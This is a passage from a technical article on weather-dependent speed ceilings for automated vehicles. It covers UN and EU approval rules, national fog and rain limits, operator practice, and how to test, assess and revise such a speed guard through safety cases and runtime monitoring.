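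The guard has to work in traffic that includes people who drive too fast for the fog, like the lorry driver. It can reduce the danger by slowing early and gradually, turning on the hazard lights and moving to the slowest lane. The floor at which a car leaves service should also depend on the road. A floor of 10 km/h may be reasonable in a town, but on a motorway the car should leave at the next exit while its ceiling is still near the speed of the traffic. Stopping in a live lane in fog would create the largest speed difference between the car and the traffic behind it.

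## Speed rules for bad weather in law and in service

A speed ceiling has to satisfy the law as well as the stopping formula. Regulators set conditions for approving an automated vehicle, and the vehicle must then obey the same speed laws as other traffic. The most precise approval rule for speed in bad weather is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, while a human driver remains available to take over.

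### Two maximum speeds in Regulation 157

The regulation defines two maximum speeds. The manufacturer declares a "specified maximum speed" of at most 130 km/h for optimum conditions. While driving, the system selects a "maximum operational speed" based on its surroundings and what its sensors can detect. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or road user at any speed up to this second maximum.

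The declared speed depends on how far ahead the system can detect a target. The regulation gives a minimum detection range for each speed and assumes braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance from the required range and dividing by the speed gives the time left for the system to respond.

| Declared maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left to respond |
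|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 63 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

Above 60 km/h, the system therefore has about half a second from detecting an obstacle to braking fully. A system that took one second would need 167 m to stop from 130 km/h, so a range of 150 m would satisfy the table but would be too short to fulfil the duty to stop.

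When a car cannot achieve these ranges or brake at 5 m/s², for example on a slippery road, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. The regulation has no formula for this, but the stopping formula gives the following maximum speeds for a response time of half a second.

| Surface | Range of 150 m | Range of 50 m |
|---|---|---|
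| Braking at 5 m/s² | 131 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Wet, friction coefficient 0.4 | 117 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Packed snow, 0.2 | 84 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Ice, 0.1 | 60 km/h | 34 km/h |

A designer who used the regulation's table as a live speed limit would account for fog but not for grip. If fog cut the range to 60 m, the table would allow 80 km/h, but on a wet road the car could stop in time only from 71 km/h or less.

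Detection range is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The system must also check itself continuously. The regulation's example is that, after the vehicle starts, the system should have detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range. This check can show that a sensor works, but one distant detection in clear air is not evidence of the sensor's range in fog a few kilometres further on.

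Manufacturers can choose how to handle a shorter range. The United Nations text lists slowing down, not switching on, and switching off and returning control to the driver. It also lists bad weather among the unplanned events that require the system to ask the driver to take over. Two approved cars could therefore respond differently to the same rain, with one slowing to 80 km/h and the other returning control to the driver.

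The required data recorder would show little about that choice. It logs each request to take over, but puts bad weather in the same category as roadworks or a load fallen from a lorry. It is not required to record changes in the maximum operational speed, so after a crash in fog, investigators would need the manufacturer's own data to find out whether the system had lowered it.

The working party responsible for the regulation adopted further amendments in September 2026. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, these concern safety management and the use of a system in more than one territory.

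### Fixed distances on a slippery road

Some of the regulation's other requirements use fixed numbers that suit a road with good grip. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap to the vehicle in front depends only on the car's speed and type. At 60 km/h, a car must leave 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. But a car on packed snow may be able to brake at only 2 m/s². If the vehicle in front has its wheels on cleared tarmac and brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs a gap of 50 m to avoid hitting it, assuming a response time of half a second.

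The regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle in front that brakes as hard as it can, so the 26.7 m gap is a minimum and a designer has to calculate a longer one for snow. Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to each country's rules on following distance.

For a vehicle that cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

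where *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is 10 m/s faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 m. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car would brake too weakly and hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of 21 km/h. The regulation accepts that a system may not avoid every collision outside the conditions it describes, but forbids it to switch off or change its strategy unreasonably. Slowing down beforehand helps because it reduces the speed difference.

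Fog also affects lane changes. If the system detects no vehicle behind in the target lane, it must assume that one is just beyond its rear detection range. For an ordinary lane change, it assumes this vehicle is travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to 160 km/h. The lane change must not force the other driver to brake harder than 3 m/s² or bring the two vehicles closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second.

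On a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, an automated car at 100 km/h therefore needs to see 81 m behind it. If it slows to 60 km/h in fog, it needs to see 156 m, because a vehicle approaching from behind could be travelling 100 km/h faster than the car. Slowing down reduces the risk ahead but can leave the car unable to change lanes.

The rule is more lenient for an emergency move onto the hard shoulder, where the system can assume that an approaching vehicle is travelling at no more than 80 km/h. A car at 60 km/h then needs a clear view of only about 15 m behind it. The regulation allows a declared speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during such a manoeuvre, which gives a car in fog a way to leave the traffic.

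### EU rules for vehicles without a driver

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive themselves without a person ready to take over, whether in set areas, on fixed routes between hubs or in automated parking. The European Commission lets these vehicles respond to bad weather or a poor road surface by temporarily lowering their maximum speed, stopping in a safe state or asking a remote operator to intervene.

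Under the definitions, weather can cause danger even when nothing in the vehicle has failed. Fog, rain, shadows and sunlight count as "operational disturbances", and heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras are examples of conditions that can create critical scenarios. A manufacturer therefore cannot limit its safety analysis to faulty parts.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation within the operational design domain. In fog, many people drive too fast to stop within the distance they can see. An automated car could do the same and still meet this standard, especially if it reacted more quickly than they do. A guard that uses the stopping formula would therefore be stricter than this definition requires.

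These rules do not allow remote operators to drive the vehicle. If it has stopped in fog, an operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Moving 200 m at that speed takes two minutes, so the vehicle needs to choose a good stopping place to begin with.

The regulation's current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. An amending act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds a separate annex of technical requirements for automated valet parking.

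### Regulation 185 and the argument for a lower speed

UN Regulation 185 will apply to a much wider range of automated vehicles, including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the text at its session of 22–26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), but the regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), giving them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Otherwise it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

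At a meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new UN rules on automated driving rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reproduces the record of that meeting. According to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must handle normal, critical and failure situations within its domain.

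Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of a parallel set of rules, now called Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles before sale. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe the weather and lighting in which the system is designed to work. The system must not cause a collision, and must try to reduce the severity of one it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so it has nothing like Regulation 157's table of speeds and detection ranges.

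Leaving out the numbers has advantages, because a table that assumes braking at 5 m/s² is wrong on ice, and a robotaxi in a city faces different hazards from a car on a motorway. But two manufacturers can then submit different speed ceilings for the same fog, and the authority has to judge the reasoning behind each. A guard with a written formula, measured detection ranges and a cautious grip estimate gives the authority something definite to check.

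The drafters considered a June 2025 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), to combine the speed and distance requirements under a general duty to adapt driving to the conditions. Such a duty covers hazards that nobody listed, but a designer still has to turn it into numbers before a guard can enforce it.

The draft regulation also bars automated vehicles from disrupting traffic unreasonably. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance clarifying that this allows normal interactions that require other people to adjust their speed. The examples on GlobalAutoRegs are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic. Slowing for fog is similar, since a careful driver would do it too. Dropping to 20 km/h on a motorway because of one lost sensor message would be much harder to defend.

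A guidance document accompanies both sets of rules, explaining the requirements with examples but adding no obligations. The working party submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session that month, and a series of workshops on applying the rules began in October. Japan has also proposed examining whether end-to-end driving models need requirements of their own, because their decisions are hard to trace or reproduce. An external speed guard would at least make one decision easy to explain for those models.

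The global rules do not automatically change American law. On 31 July 2026 the US regulator opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, and it plans to take comments for a year. The guidance's proposed chapters cover subjects such as safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance, but none has weather in its title. China's representative told the UN working party in January that her country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

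Britain is developing its own standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government gathered evidence for the statement in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. The Highway Code already gives "careful and competent" a meaning in bad weather, because it tells drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

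### Speed limits for drivers

Regulation 157 requires a car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. A guard for a car that crosses borders therefore needs each country's bad-weather speed limits as well as the speed ceiling it calculates itself.

Germany has a fixed speed limit of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 m. The rule is easy to remember, and on many roads the marker posts stand 50 m apart, so a driver who cannot see the next post knows the limit applies. The table compares this limit with the stopping formula for a response time of 1 second.

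| Surface | Calculated ceiling with 50 m clear | Clear distance needed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 73 km/h | 28 m |
| Wet | 59 km/h | 38 m |
| Packed snow | 44 km/h | 63 m |
| Ice | 32 km/h | 112 m |

On a wet road, the German limit of 50 km/h leaves a margin until visibility falls to 38 m. On packed snow, 50 km/h is too fast when visibility is 50 m, and on ice it is too fast even at 100 m. The law covers these cases with a second duty that sets no fixed speed. Drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see, or within half of it on a road so narrow that oncoming traffic could be in danger. The fixed limit applies as well, but never permits a higher speed than this duty allows.

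A car whose lidar detects obstacles only up to 20 m away in such fog could also obey the 50 km/h limit and still break the duty to stop in time, because on a wet road it can stop within that distance only at 33 km/h or less.

France uses the same 50 km/h limit when visibility is below 50 m. In rain, its general limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h on motorways and from 110 to 100 km/h on dual carriageways. The motorway reduction does not fully offset the loss of grip. A car at 130 km/h on a dry road needs 131 m to stop, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7. At 110 km/h on a wet road, with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 150 m. It would have to slow to 102 km/h to stop within 131 m.

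The French limit also depends on whether it is raining, which is easy to check but only loosely related to grip. A road can stay slippery after the rain stops, while a few drops on warm tarmac may make little difference. The 110 km/h limit is above the aquaplaning threshold of roughly 94 km/h for a typical car tyre, so it may be far too fast where the water is deep.

Other countries rely mainly on broadly worded duties. California's basic speed law, for example, prohibits driving faster than is reasonable or prudent given the weather, visibility, traffic and road surface. Courts can apply it to hazards that legislators didn't foresee, but usually only after something has gone wrong, whereas a guard's speed limit must be set beforehand.

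Engineers can combine both kinds of law by having the guard apply the lowest of three speeds: the posted limit, any fixed weather limit and the calculated ceiling. On a French motorway in rain, with 100 m of clear road, these are 130, 110 and 88 km/h, so the guard applies 88. The fixed weather limit needs its own trigger, such as the rain sensor or a visibility estimate. Without one, the car would break the law in rain whenever its sight distance and grip seemed good enough for a speed above the weather limit.

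### Variable limits on motorways

Road authorities can also measure the weather themselves and display a lower speed limit on signs. Research on human drivers shows how much these signs change the speed of the traffic that an automated car has to join.

On Finland's E18, weather and road-surface stations controlled the displayed speed limit. Pirkko Rämä (1999) found that lowering the limit from 100 to 80 km/h in winter reduced the average speed of cars in free-flowing traffic by 3.4 km/h. Drivers slowed by another 6.3 km/h because of the conditions. The signs helped most when the danger was hard to see.

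The two reductions total less than 10 km/h. Slowing from 100 to 90 km/h shortens a car's braking distance by about 19%, while halving the grip doubles it. Most drivers in such conditions would still need more distance to stop than they would on a dry road. An automated car that obeyed the 80 km/h sign exactly would also be slower than many of the vehicles around it.

On the Dutch A16 motorway near Breda, sensors measured visibility, and overhead signs lowered the speed limit to 80 km/h and then to 60 km/h as fog thickened. Hogema and van der Horst (1997) compared driving there with and without the signs and found that the signs reduced average speed in fog by a further 8 to 10 km/h. In extremely dense fog, with visibility below 35 m, drivers went faster with the signs than without them. The lowest limit the signs could show was 60 km/h, but the stopping formula gives 47 km/h for 35 m of visibility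 on a wet road.

A displayed limit can therefore encourage people to drive too fast if its lowest step is too high. The same can happen in an automated car if the planner uses the guard's ceiling as its target speed. If the guard's lowest tier is 60 km/h, the car will then drive at 60 in fog that requires 47. The guard needs a tier low enough for the worst conditions in which it lets the car drive.

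Signs may also affect some drivers more than others. Ulfarsson, Shankar and Vu (2005) studied variable signs on Interstate 90 at Snoqualmie Pass in Washington State, where snow is common. Average speed fell, but speeds varied more between drivers. This may offset some of the safety gained from lower speeds, because faster vehicles catch up with slower ones more often.

Effects on crashes are harder to establish than effects on speed. Suppose a stretch of motorway has four fog crashes a year and a sign prevents one of them a year. Crash counts vary so much from year to year that researchers would need about 28 years of records from before the sign was installed and 28 from after for the difference to reach two standard deviations. They can shorten this by combining data from many roads, but then the signs, weather and traffic differ between sites. A speed guard's effect on speed will likewise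 be measurable long before any reduction in crashes.

Automated cars could make these systems work better because they can receive the displayed limit directly and obey it fully. The authority bases that limit on what it expects of ordinary drivers and vehicles, so the limit can lower the car's own maximum speed but should never raise it.

### What operators do in bad weather

Operators respond to bad weather mainly by driving more slowly, avoiding the affected roads or stopping the service. Their choice depends on what their vehicles can measure and whether someone is available to take over.

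Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the fleet has to detect bad weather itself. In 2022 the company described using its cars as mobile weather stations, with sensors that measured rain and fog. Their combined readings can show where fog lies across a city and how it moves, which no single car could observe. This gives a guard the advance warning it needs, at least on streets where another car has recently passed.

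Suspending the service is the simplest option when the danger affects a whole area. Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash flood warning in December 2025. A speed ceiling is poorly suited to flooding because a car cannot easily detect how deep the water is. If the water may be deep enough to stall the car or carry it away, no forward speed is safe, so the guard should limit where the car may go. It could use a list of closed roads and a rule against entering standing water of unknown depth, but the second rule depends on distinguishing standing water from a harmless wet surface.

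An operator also has to decide what happens to cars already on the road. On a foggy morning in April 2023, several Waymo cars stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic. The company said it would improve how its cars handled fog and where they pulled over. Stopping kept the cars from driving beyond their detection range, but they blocked the road when other drivers could see them only from a short distance. If an operator reduces service as fog develops, before visibility reaches the limit, its cars can still drive to suitable places to stop.

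Lorry operators have more control over timing because they can delay a departure when a storm is forecast. A fixed route also makes it easier to find stopping places in advance, but the weather can change along a route of several hundred kilometres, so the forecast has to cover the whole journey. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, at first only by day and in good weather, and planned to add night driving and bad weather later.

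Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a conditional system approved under Regulation 157, can hand control to the driver. A moisture sensor in the wheel arch detects water thrown up by the tyres, which helps the system identify a wet road even after the rain has stopped, when a windscreen rain sensor cannot. The system is unavailable in heavy rain and the person drives, so the manufacturer does not need to calculate a speed limit for those conditions, but the system must detect the rain early enough for a safe handover.

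These responses also affect how to read operators' safety records. A fleet that stays off the road in storms will have few crashes in storms, and its average crash rate will mostly reflect easier conditions. To judge the fleet's speed ceiling for rain, a regulator would need to know how far it drove in rain, its speeds in rain and how often it withdrew.

### The American investigation into Tesla

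The most prominent investigation into driving automation in reduced visibility began in October 2024, when the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible. The inquiry followed four reported crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

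The regulator set out to examine whether Full Self-Driving could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. An environment guard would detect the reduced visibility, and the response would be a lower speed ceiling or a handover. The system relies on cameras, so a low sun can cause errors in both the driving model and any visibility estimate made from the same images.

A supervised car still needs a speed ceiling in poor visibility. Glare that affects the cameras may also dazzle the driver, who then cannot correct what the cameras have missed. Even with a clear view, a driver who is not expecting to brake may take longer to react than the software. If the driver takes 2 seconds to notice a hazard and brake, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 m before it starts to slow. A lower speed gives both the system and the driver more time, and it does not depend on either of them recognising the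 hazard first.

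## Testing a guard and arguing that it is adequate

An assessor needs more than a list of passed tests to approve a speed guard, so the developer submits a safety case. Under the definition that Hawkins and colleagues use, a safety case covers only "a given application in a given operating environment". Evidence from rain in Britain therefore does not support a claim about ice in Norway. The assessor mostly looks for defeaters, which are reasons why the safety case's argument might fail.

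Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Suppose a developer claims that the guard lowers the limit within one second of the car entering fog. A log showing that this took three seconds rebuts the claim. Discovering that every test used the same fog machine undercuts the claim, which may still be true but has weaker support.

The case for a speed guard rests on four claims:

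- The envelope is right. A car at or below the speed ceiling can stop within the distance that its sensors can see is clear.
- The guard detects a breach early enough to act on it.
- Recovery works. The car slows down without skidding or creating a new danger.
- The guard and the planner do not fail together.

### Defeaters and the evidence that answers them

Four of the defeaters from the workshops that Bloomfield and colleagues held matter most for a speed guard.

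A speed guard that slows the car unnecessarily can endanger the traffic behind. The developer should record how often the guard slowed the car when its speed was already safe, and how close the following vehicles came each time. The developer should also record delay, since timeouts increased with the KAUST and Antioquia guard.

A guard may also take longer to finish its checks than the stopping formula allows for response time. The evidence should be the slowest response that engineers measured under the heaviest computing load, because the average can be acceptable even when some responses are late. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an alert when the system is falling behind. A speed guard could lower its limit in response. On a wet road with 50 m clear, a rise in response time from 1 to 1.5 seconds lowers the ceiling from 59 to 53 km/h.

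A single cause may disable both the guard and the planner. The templates offer three ways to address this: give the guard a different type of input, run it on a separate computer, or justify a stated degree of dependence. An assessor should ask for a list of everything the guard and planner share, including cameras, clocks, power supplies, maps and satellite positioning. Engineers can then make each shared item fail in turn and check that the car still slows down.

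Finally, the tests may not cover the whole envelope. A speed ceiling depends on detection range, grip, slope, curvature and standing water, and ten values of each give 100,000 combinations. Software can run all of them in minutes, but a test track can cover only a few dozen. The developer should therefore test the calculation on every combination in software and use the track to check the physics at selected points.

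No list of defeaters is complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published safety cases, and an assessor can use the classification to look for types that the developer has left out.

### Measuring false alarms and misses

Because a simple guard usually trades misses against false alarms, an assessor needs both rates. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that cover both. In their simplest form, each is a share of all the cases tested:

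- safety gain: dangerous errors that the monitor caught;
- residual hazard: dangerous errors that it missed;
- availability cost: safe outputs that it rejected.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. Readers can use this sum to check published results, because it should be the same for all monitors tested on the same component and data.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used these measures to test an environment guard in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. The guard learns readable if-then rules that link conditions, such as weather, time of day and image contrast, to errors by a camera-based object detector. From 6,127 road images, it formed ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. They excluded both groups from the operational design domain,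 then tested the guard on other images from that domain.

The table shows the results for dangerous misses, in which the detector overlooked a car directly ahead. The last column is reconstructed from the published shares.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Dangerous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 |
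| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 |

The first two columns should have the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Most of the difference would disappear if some rows were calculated as shares of all 2,626 validation images and others as shares of the 87% within the domain. The whole comparison would then depend on about 13 images.

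Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor reduces the remaining hazard without making the detector much less available. The table supports only the claim about availability, because the monitor rejected few good images but caught none of the dangerous misses. They argue that there was little safety left to gain because the domain already excluded the worst conditions. That explains why there were so few dangerous misses, but not why the monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught 11, but only by rejecting about three-quarters of all images.

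The readable rules are still useful because an engineer can see from them that the detector does badly on dark city streets. The engineer can then make the speed guard assume a shorter detection range there.

A better test of a monitor is to compare the share of dangerous cases it catches with the share of safe cases it rejects. If the two are equal, the monitor is no better than chance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Three monitors together caught 48% of the network's errors and rejected 39% of its correct outputs. In dense simulated fog, a monitor that looked for unusual images caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct outputs. It detected the fog but did not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.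 Such a monitor would be adequate for a guard that only has to lower a speed limit in fog, but not for one that decides whether to trust each detection.

To apply the measures to a speed guard, engineers need to know the true ceiling at each moment. They can calculate it afterwards from reference measurements, using equipment such as a friction-measuring trailer and targets at surveyed distances. They should also weight each error by its size, because allowing 2 km/h too much is less serious than allowing 30 km/h too much.

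#### What the log has to record

A safe outcome after a guard brakes does not show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using data from before the guard acted. The reconstruction depends on a model of how other road users would have responded, so it may be inconclusive.

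The log must also record false alarms and misses separately. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many of them were dangerous situations that the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

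### How much testing a claim needs

A guard with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms across a fleet. If a guard makes ten checks a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it raises one every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, the guards make 360 million checks and raise about 360 false alarms a day.

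Misses are harder to count because they should be rare. Suppose a guard has a probability *p* of missing a dangerous situation. The probability that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

so a guard with no misses in *n* trials has a miss rate below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean record over 300 trials supports a miss rate below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the guard needs 30,000 trials without a miss, or about 47,000 if it misses once.

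A trial here means a situation in which the guard should act. Ten hours of driving in sunshine produce 360,000 checks but no evidence that the guard can detect fog.

The trials must also be independent, and checks made a tenth of a second apart are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a sudden change in driving conditions can make an autonomous vehicle very likely to commit a series of mistakes. An hour in one storm gives 36,000 checks. If they were independent and none missed, they would support a claimed miss rate below 0.01%. But if a wet lens would have made them all fail together, the hour counts as only one trial. Twenty such storms without a miss support only a claim that the guard fails in fewer than about 14% of storms.

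Salvi and colleagues built a safety case using a miss rate of about 23% per image, and assumed that 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash with a stopped car. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 800 million. But a detector that misses a car in one image will often miss it in the next, because the two images are almost identical, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 23%. Salvi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every miss as a crash, which is safe but very pessimistic.

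Salako and Zhao found that, in some scenarios, a system that never fails in testing deserves less confidence than one that fails a few times. A long run of successes may mean that the tests were too much alike. An assessor should therefore count the different storms, roads and vehicles that the tests covered, and give little weight to the number of checks.

### A test plan for the speed guard

Version 1.1 of the York guidance lists four documents the developer should produce at this stage. The verification strategy explains why the chosen mixture of testing and mathematical proof is adequate. The plan specifies each test and its required result, and explains why the tests cover enough. The log records what each engineer did and when, along with any problems and how the engineers fixed them. The results show whether the system met each safety requirement.

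Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the tests cover every safety requirement, enough combinations of conditions, the expected driving scenarios and rare but dangerous events. They advise developers of autonomous systems to use formal proof cautiously and combine it with testing, because the mathematical model may not match the real vehicle. A speed guard's switching rules are simple enough to prove correct, but a proof cannot show that the friction estimate is correct.

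The plan below is for the earlier guard with speed tiers, on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The four tiers need clear distances of 86, 53, 27 and 10 m.

**Boundary cases.** Engineers lower the detection range to just above and just below each requirement.

| Tier | Range just above | Expected limit | Range just below | Expected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 87 m | 80 km/h | 85 m | 60 km/h |
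| 60 km/h | 54 m | 60 km/h | 52 m | 40 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 28 m | 40 km/h | 26 m | 20 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 11 m | 20 km/h | 9 m | Leave service |

They then repeat this for grip. With a range of 86 m, a grip estimate of 0.40 should keep the limit at 80 km/h, and one of 0.39 should lower it to 60 km/h. Raising the limit needs separate tests of the 20% margin and the one-minute wait. When the limit is 60 km/h, a range of 102 m should not raise it, however long that range lasts. A range of 104 m should raise it after 60 seconds but not after 59.

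Two tests check how the guard responds to sudden changes in range. In the first, the range drops from 200 to 50 m between two readings, and the limit should fall from 80 to 40 km/h in the next cycle. In the second, the range alternates between 80 and 90 m every second for ten minutes, and the limit should fall to 60 km/h once and stay there.

Engineers test how the guard handles wrong or missing weather data by freezing a camera image, delaying a message, swapping metres for kilometres and sending impossible values, such as a negative visibility range. They check that the speed limit drops to 20 km/h when a reading exceeds its permitted age, and that one lost message does not lower it. The most important test freezes the planner's camera while fog thickens, to check whether the guard can detect the fog another way.

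Test tracks can imitate ice with wet basalt or ceramic tiles. If the friction coefficient is 0.1 and a soft target is 50 m ahead, a car travelling at 32 km/h should stop before reaching it. Engineers should also drive from wet asphalt onto the tiles, so that the guard's initial friction estimate is too high, and test with only the left or right wheels on the tiles. They should repeat the stops with worn tyres and a full load. Twenty successful stops are too few to establish a low failure rate, but one stop that is much too long can show that the formula or its inputs are wrong.

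**Replay of logged storms.** Engineers feed recorded sensor data through the guard and compare its limits with the true ceilings. They should keep some storms out of tuning, because good results on the storms used to tune the guard are weak evidence of how it will perform in the next one. Replay cannot test recovery, because the recorded car keeps its original speed whatever the guard commands. Engineers need a simulator or a track to see what happens after the guard acts.

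The same automatic checks can be used for all five groups, because checks like those Harper and colleagues wrote for the Highway Code can run both in a simulator and on a vehicle. For a speed guard, one check could require the commanded speed never to exceed the limit, except while the car is slowing to it. Another could require a minute of good readings before the limit rises, and a third could require the limit to fall within a tenth of a second of a bad reading.

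### What simulation cannot show about grip and spray

Simulation suits the boundary cases, sudden changes and bad data, because these test the guard's logic. It is much weaker evidence about real roads, because engineers choose the friction values and the location of any ice. A run with a friction coefficient of 0.4 shows what the guard does at 0.4, but not whether a particular wet road offers that much grip or whether the car could measure it.

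Spray has the same problem. The amount depends on water depth, tyre tread, speed, wind and the shape of the vehicle in front. Some of it leaves dirt on the sensor when it dries, which may affect readings long after the road is dry. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a fully virtual test may leave out factors such as the effects of a wet surface on equipment, changes in temperature and feedback from a bumpy road.

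Engineers can narrow the gap by connecting real components to the simulation, for example a real camera behind a wet windscreen. Hawkins and colleagues say this can make the input data more representative, but they still require a justification for the simulation as a whole. For grip and spray, that justification has to come from measurements on real roads. If a developer has no such measurements, the assessor should accept the simulated results only as evidence about the software.

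### Signs in service that the limit is wrong

The York guidance covers work before deployment, but even a sound safety case can become wrong later. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose asking before launch what future evidence would defeat each claim in the case. For each kind of evidence, the developer decides what to monitor and what level should trigger a review. The table applies this to the speed guard.

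| Sign in service | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Wheels slip under braking that the grip estimate should allow | Grip estimate too high |
| Sensors first detect objects closer than the assumed range | Detection range too long |
| One car slows far more often than others on the same road | Dirty or badly calibrated sensor |
| Following vehicles often brake hard after the guard acts | Limit falls too far or too fast |
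| The guard never acts during a severe storm | Frozen data or a disconnected guard |

A trigger for review has to allow for chance. In one of their examples, a review starts when a fleet's missed pedestrian detections per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in testing by 10%. If testing predicted five misses per 1,000 miles, six or more would trigger a review, and chance alone would produce that many in 38% of 1,000-mile periods. Pooling results over a longer distance makes such false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of a real fault. A single serious event, such as a car sliding through a junction below its speed ceiling, should start a review immediately.

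After a trigger, the developer works out which parts of the safety case the new evidence affects. If it finds a good rebuttal, for example that the problem came from one badly fitted sensor, it should record that rebuttal. Otherwise, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect the developer to act, perhaps by lowering the operating speed, avoiding certain conditions or withdrawing the fleet. The developer must also add the temporary restriction to the safety case.

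### Revising the guard without loosening it unnoticed

Most of the pressure on a guard in service is to raise its limits, because passengers and operators notice every false alarm but usually notice a miss only if something is in the way. If engineers respond to complaints by raising a 60 km/h limit by 3% eight times, each change looks harmless, but together they raise the limit to 76 km/h and increase the stopping distance on a wet road from 52 to 78 m.

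To prevent this, engineers should compare each new version with both the one it replaces and the one that the assessor originally approved. They can run both versions on the same logged storms and list every moment when the new one allows a higher speed. Each moment needs evidence that the higher speed is safe. Someone who did not request the change should approve it. Engineers should also check how a lower limit affects the traffic behind.

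The reasons for a limit are easily lost when staff leave. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater. The record includes who raised the defeater and why, which version and conditions it applies to, how the developer dealt with it, the remaining risk and what should reopen the question. It also keeps rejected arguments. They based the card on a review of 46 papers and tried it on two case studies, but have not yet tested whether it helps engineers in practice.

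For the speed guard, a card might record that a car slid on a bridge at 55 km/h, that engineers then used the grip value for ice whenever the road may be wet and the temperature is below 3°C, and that bridges colder than the surrounding air remain a risk. An engineer who later wants to lower that threshold to 1°C to reduce false alarms would find the card and have to show that the car would not slide on that bridge with the new threshold.
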